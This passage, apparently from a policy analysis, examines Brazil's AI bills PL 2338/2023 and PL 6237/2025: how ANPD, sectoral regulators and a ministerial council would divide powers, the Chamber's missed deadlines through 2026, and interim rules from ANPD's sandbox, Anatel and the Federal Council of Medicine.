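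For harder cases, she proposed a structured negotiation between two or more regulators and CRIA, the SIA's forum for regulators and civil society. They would present their positions, debate them, choose the priority questions and record their points of agreement, which the resulting rules would have to include. Federal law has had a similar procedure since 2021, but it requires at least three participants, and Palma knew of no case in which the government had used it.

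If a regulator still believed that another had regulated matters within its jurisdiction, it could file an appeal, which would suspend the disputed rule. A sectoral authority could challenge an ANPD rule that was not general, harmed its industry or created excessive bureaucracy. ANPD could challenge a sectoral rule that contradicted its general rules or broke an agreement between the two bodies. If the appeal failed, the case could go to one of two dispute-resolution chambers at the Attorney General's Office (AGU), the federal government's legal service. Palma took both ideas from an April 2024 proposal by a group at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a university.

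This part of Palma's opinion responds most directly to the gap in the Senate's text, but is also the least finished. She drafted clauses for the agenda and the negotiation, but not for the appeals or the AGU's role. "Excessive bureaucracy" is a vague ground for appeal, and a sectoral authority could use it to delay almost any ANPD rule. Palma also left the overlapping powers in article 25 unchanged, so ANPD and Anvisa could still disagree about the scan software, though they would have more ways to resolve the disagreement.

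Palma thought that making the regulatory agencies follow ANPD's common rules on penalties would violate their autonomy. She proposed either limiting those rules to ANPD's own cases or letting each authority write its own. Either change would fit the agencies' existing procedures, but a bank and a hospital could then receive quite different fines for the same breach of the AI law.

### Where the sides really disagree

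**Are AI risks specific to each sector?** Kaufman and Palma both stressed how much AI uses differ. Their case is strong for technical safety, because Anvisa is better placed than ANPD to judge whether software misses tumours. But some risks are much the same in every sector. A person whom software rejects for a job needs an explanation whether the employer is a bank or a furniture shop. Carneiro and Fernandes report that Goudinho argued in Fortaleza for rules based on the risk of a use rather than the type of industry. At the September hearing, he had described a language model that one customer uses in retail and another for medical diagnosis. His point was about developers' liability, but the example also shows the limits of a purely sectoral system, because the model's developer belongs to neither industry.

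**Can ANPD handle matters beyond personal data?** Kaufman may be right that most AI applications use no personal data, but the bill's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk uses. At an earlier Senate hearing, a speaker pointed out that many of these do involve personal data, including uses in employment, migration control and health, according to LGPD Brasil's *Audiência pública destaca regulação da IA*. The speaker added that the line between personal and other data is fluid. ANPD's experience is therefore relevant to much of the high-risk list. But supporters of a strong coordinator have not shown that ANPD could judge the engineering of a self-driving car or a water-supply system. They make a better case for common rules on rights than for powers to overrule a sectoral authority on technical questions.

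Palma warned that if regulators fail to coordinate, a company may face several proceedings over the same facts and receive contradictory decisions. Kaufman's proposal would reduce this risk by leaving most companies with one AI regulator. Data Privacy Brasil would give ANPD the lead in inspections and encourage joint investigations. Under either proposal, ANPD would keep its power to enforce the LGPD, so a bank whose credit model uses personal data would answer to both ANPD and the Central Bank. The proposals would determine whether ANPD could also examine that model under the AI law.

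## The government's own bill and the delayed report, December 2025 to December 2026

President Lula sent Congress the government's own design for the SIA on 8 December 2025, while the special committee was still waiting for Ribeiro's report. The bill, PL 6237/2025, has 14 articles. Marques Junior (2025), of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, asked the institute's AI commission for an opinion and attached the bill's text and the ministers' explanatory memorandum.

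### Why the government sent a second bill

Three ministers, including those for public management and justice, signed the memorandum. They argued that the federal executive would face new demands related to AI and should itself propose how to organise for them. They also wanted one system to cover both the promotion and the regulation of AI, so the bill adds the word "Development" to the SIA's full name.

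There is a constitutional reason for a separate bill, although the memorandum does not cite the Constitution. Under article 61, only the President may introduce bills that create ministries or other bodies of the federal administration. The Supreme Court applies the same rule to bills that change the duties of existing bodies, and it has held that a law that breaks the rule is unconstitutional even if the President signs it.

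The same issue arose when ANPD was created. In 2018 Congress wrote the agency into the LGPD, but President Michel Temer vetoed those articles because only the President could propose them. He then created ANPD himself.

The Senate's text of PL 2338/2023 gives ANPD new duties and creates two committees, but a senator introduced the bill, not the government. A company fined under it could therefore ask a court to strike down ANPD's powers. Juliana Oms, an adviser to Brazil's internet steering committee, CGI.br, told its members in January 2026 that the government's bill complemented PL 2338/2023 and avoided this "defect of initiative", according to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 23 de janeiro de 2026* (2026).

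It is unclear who first raised the objection to the Senate's text. According to the Senado Federal, Portinho and Mecias de Jesus gave other reasons when they tried to remove ANPD's full powers in 2024.

The government's bill cannot work alone. It refers to duties "in this Law" that it does not contain. It has no initial list of high-risk uses, no rights for people affected by AI, and almost no duties for companies. But if Congress passed both bills unchanged, Brazil would have two conflicting versions of the SIA.

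The deputies could copy the government's articles into PL 2338/2023, but a court might still object that a senator introduced that bill. Passing two separate laws would reduce this risk and give the Chamber the last word on the government's articles. Bills from the President start in the Chamber, so the Senate would review PL 6237/2025 and the deputies could then reject the Senate's changes. The Senate has the last word on PL 2338/2023 because that bill started there.

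### What the bill would change

| | Senate's text | Government's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the SIA | None; ANPD coordinates | CBIA, a council of ministers and ANPD |
| ANPD's binding general rules | Three subjects, jointly with other SIA members | Open-ended list, after non-binding consultation |
| ANPD as residual regulator | Economic activities | Economic and social activities |
| Criteria for new high-risk uses | 11 | Seven |
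| Audits | ANPD could audit in any sector | Each regulator audits in its own field |
| Members of CRIA | Regulators and civil society | Civil society and business |
| Penalties | Six, with a maximum fine | None listed |

Article 1 of the bill would make the Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) the top body for national AI policy. Its members would be the heads of ANPD and of up to five ministries. Later rules would set which ministries are included and how the council votes. Anatel, Anvisa and the Central Bank would have no seat.

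Under Article 2, the council would coordinate government policy on research, innovation and the effects of AI on workers. It would also approve strategic guidelines for AI regulation, set guidelines for coordinating the sectoral authorities, and demand reviews of the high-risk list. It would have to consult the other SIA members before approving any guidelines, but their comments would not be binding.

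Article 5 would let ANPD write binding general rules without the other regulators' agreement, though it would have to consult them and publish its analysis of their comments. The bill keeps the three subjects in the Senate's text, but only as examples. Data Privacy Brasil had asked for an open-ended list, and Palma had recommended that consultation not bind ANPD. The bill does not adopt Palma's other proposal, to define a "general" rule, so ANPD and the sectoral authorities could still disagree about where ANPD's powers end.

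The residual powers in article 6 would grow to cover "social" activities, probably including those of charities, clubs and other organisations that do not run a business. The powers would still depend on whether an activity has its own regulator, so the article leaves unclear who would supervise a bank's hiring tool.

**High-risk uses.** Under article 7, ANPD, the CBIA or a sectoral authority could propose adding a use to the high-risk list. The sectoral authority for the field would decide, or ANPD where there is none. The steps before a decision would be much the same as in the Senate's text and would include consulting the rest of the SIA. The regulator would weigh the likelihood and severity of harm, including harm to children, health and cybersecurity. ANPD would standardise the procedure.

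Article 8 gives **sectoral authorities** the power to make specific rules, inspect and punish, as the Senate's version did. It also shifts several powers towards them. They would order audits and reclassify individual systems in their own fields, while ANPD would do so only as residual regulator. ANPD would thus lose its separate power under the AI law to audit a bank's credit model, but would keep its powers under the LGPD.

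Sectoral authorities would also decide how often companies in their fields must update impact assessments. Anvisa could choose a three-year interval for software that reads medical scans, even if ANPD preferred one year. However, the "procedures" for these assessments appear in both ANPD's and the sectoral authorities' lists of powers, which could produce new disputes.

Any of these regulators could designate a general-purpose model as "of material relevance", but the bill does not define the term or attach consequences to it. Two regulators could also reach different conclusions about the same model. Article 12 contains a more concrete power, which would let a sectoral authority require a qualified professional to take technical responsibility for a high-risk system before it goes on the market.

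Article 10 allows ANPD and sectoral authorities to investigate together when they have a well-founded suspicion of a breach. Article 11 largely keeps the Senate's provisions on the competition authority, Cade, including Cade's power to order access to the training data of high-risk systems.

ANPD could sign agreements with other regulators about who does what. But the bill does not adopt Palma's appeals, and its version of CRIA would no longer bring the regulators together. The CBIA's guidelines on coordination come closest to a way of settling disputes.

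The bill repeatedly gives regulators the power to punish but lists no penalties. Regulators generally need a statutory basis for penalties, so they would depend on article 50 of PL 2338/2023, which is in the Senate's chapter on the SIA. If the deputies replaced that whole chapter with the government's text, they would also delete the fines.

### Could ministers steer ANPD?

ANPD told the Senate in 2024 that the coordinator should be free from hierarchical control, but the government's bill puts ministers above the coordinator, at least on policy. How much control they would gain depends on three phrases of different strength.

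The strongest wording is in article 2, under which the CBIA would approve guidelines for AI regulation "to be implemented by" ANPD and the sectoral authorities. Article 9 is nearly as firm, since regulators would have to observe the council's guidelines when they decide which duties to relax or waive. Article 8 is weaker, since regulators would only need to take the council's guidance into account when they make rules, inspect and punish.

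If the ministers approved a guideline in favour of lighter impact assessments to help Brazilian start-ups, ANPD would find it hard to refuse, because article 9 covers this kind of decision. The ministers could not order ANPD to close a case against a particular start-up. The bill does not let the CBIA decide cases, hear appeals or remove directors, and ANPD's autonomy as a regulatory agency would remain in its own law.

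Article 2 preserves the powers of other public bodies when the council sets broad AI policy, but it does not repeat that safeguard for regulatory guidelines. It also does not specify how detailed a "strategic" guideline may be. The council could use a very specific guideline to decide a question that ANPD would otherwise have settled on technical grounds, and a court might then have to rule on whether the guideline conflicted with the agency's autonomy.

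Brazil already has a comparable arrangement in finance. The National Monetary Council, which consists of two ministers and the head of the Central Bank, sets policy that the Central Bank and the CVM carry out. A council of ministers can therefore coexist with independent supervision. AI differs in that ministries are heavy users of it. ANPD would monitor the transparency of high-risk systems in the federal administration, so some of the ministers who set guidelines for ANPD would also run bodies it monitors.

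The worry is therefore justified for exemptions and general policy, and much weaker for individual investigations and fines.

### How Anatel and CGI.br responded

Some participants in the hearings had suggested a larger role for Anatel, but the agency did not ask to lead. In Report 183/2025, its planning and regulation department supported the bill and accepted ANPD as the body that would coordinate the system and issue general rules, according to the law firm Lefosse (2026). The department also wanted the bill to preserve and strengthen the sectoral agencies' powers. Article 8 partly does this, but ANPD's open-ended power to make general rules works against this aim.

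CGI.br, whose members come from government, business, civil society and research, discussed both bills on 23 January 2026. Oms described the CBIA as the highest regulatory authority under the government's bill, whereas the Senate's text gave that place to ANPD. Oms's description identifies the main change in the balance of power, but it goes slightly beyond the bill's wording, which makes the CBIA the highest body for AI *policy* and leaves binding general rules to ANPD.

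The members did not take a position on the CBIA. They agreed on three notes:

- a request for reasonable time to study the rapporteur's text before a vote;
- a technical contribution on PL 2338/2023;
- a note on PL 6237/2025 that would make the case for CGI.br's own seat on CRIA.

The technical note drew some dissent. Henrique Faulhaber, who represents business, liked the decentralised structure but opposed making detailed comments while nobody knew what Ribeiro would propose. The staff draft also recommended putting credit scoring back on the high-risk list, which would give the Central Bank more to supervise from the start.

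### A year of missed dates

At the January meeting, CGI.br's advisers expected a vote as early as February. The government and Ribeiro were trying to attach Redata, a tax regime for data centres, to the AI bill, and the provisional measure that created Redata was due to expire on 25 February. But Cristiane Rauen of the industry ministry told CGI.br that joining the two would delay both, and industry associations made the same argument in a joint statement on 29 January.

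The February vote did not happen. That month, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, gave Ribeiro a separate Redata bill to report on. By June, Ribeiro had ruled out putting the incentives in the AI bill (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*).

Motta and Ribeiro then agreed on a firmer timetable, with the report due on 19 May and a plenary vote on 27 May, but missed both dates. In *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), the law firm TozziniFreire blames the delay on political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar.

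On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week. Lins reported his three reasons: Ribeiro had not finished his report, overdue bills with priority were blocking the Chamber's agenda, and talks with the Senate were continuing. Motta did not mention the SIA, and copyright and the data-centre incentives were also at issue, so the delay cannot safely be attributed to the dispute over ANPD.

No report had appeared by early December, after the October elections. *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (Prado, 2026), published on 27 November, still described Ribeiro as the AI rapporteur and quoted the director of Sleeping Giants Brasil, a campaign group, who accused him of trying to hollow out AI regulation. Without a published draft, nobody outside the negotiations can check whether the accusation is true of the SIA.

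The Chamber did pass a related bill on 3 December, which would regulate digital markets and create a new unit in Cade, and sent it to the Senate, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*.

The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, temporary committees end with the legislature, but bills from the Senate and from the President carry over. If Ribeiro does not report before then, the new Chamber will need another committee or another route to the plenary.

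### What regulators did without an AI law

ANPD's main experiment is its regulatory sandbox, which began its first cycle on 18 March 2026 and was due to run until December. TozziniFreire describe the three participants:

- Metatext, which makes a security platform for autonomous AI agents;
- Synapse AI, which is developing real-time railway management;
- Prevvine, which has built a medical tool with customised language models.

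ANPD published its first monitoring report on 2 July. The findings were mostly about organisation, such as the companies' need for better communication with the University of São Paulo's AI centre, which takes part in the project. The companies were also trying out safeguards. Metatext used synthetic data, Synapse replaced identifying details with codes, and Prevvine had medical professionals help assess its system. Later cycles were to cover digital security, transparency and data governance.

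The sandbox gives ANPD practical experience with products outside ordinary data protection, including two in fields that have their own regulators. But three volunteers in an early cycle are weak evidence of how the agency would supervise thousands of companies, some of them unwilling. The sandbox does not create rules for anyone outside it, and ANPD's power to punish still comes from the LGPD and other existing laws.

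Anatel has gone further in writing rules. Article 40 of its Resolution 777/2025, published in April 2025, requires telecoms companies that use AI to follow eight principles, including non-discrimination, privacy, reliability and explainability. The principles apply to customer service, fraud detection and network management. Anatel can enforce them against the operators it regulates, but such broad principles leave much room for argument about what counts as a breach. Anatel has no general authority over the outside developers that supply the operators' AI.

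In medicine, the most detailed rules come from the Federal Council of Medicine, the doctors' professional body. Its Resolution 2,454/2026, in force since 26 August 2026, treats AI as a support tool and leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to the doctor. It bans AI systems from giving diagnoses, prognoses or treatment decisions directly to patients, and requires medical institutions that develop or contract AI systems to set up internal governance. The council can discipline doctors who break the rules, but taking unsafe software off the market is Anvisa's job. The council also has little power over technology companies that offer health chatbots without involving doctors.

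The CVM took a smaller step with Resolution 246 of 30 July 2026, which created a financial technology division. The division's work includes guidelines for the use of advanced analytical tools and support for the regulator's next sandbox. As TozziniFreire describe it, the resolution reorganises the CVM and does not yet give asset managers or brokers any new duties, although they expect concrete consequences for both groups.

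These rules follow the sectoral model that Kaufman defended at the hearings, but without a coordinator. Patients have some protection when doctors use AI, as do telecoms customers when operators use it. A job applicant rejected by a furniture retailer's software still has only general law, mainly the LGPD's right to a review of automated decisions and the ban on discrimination in employment.
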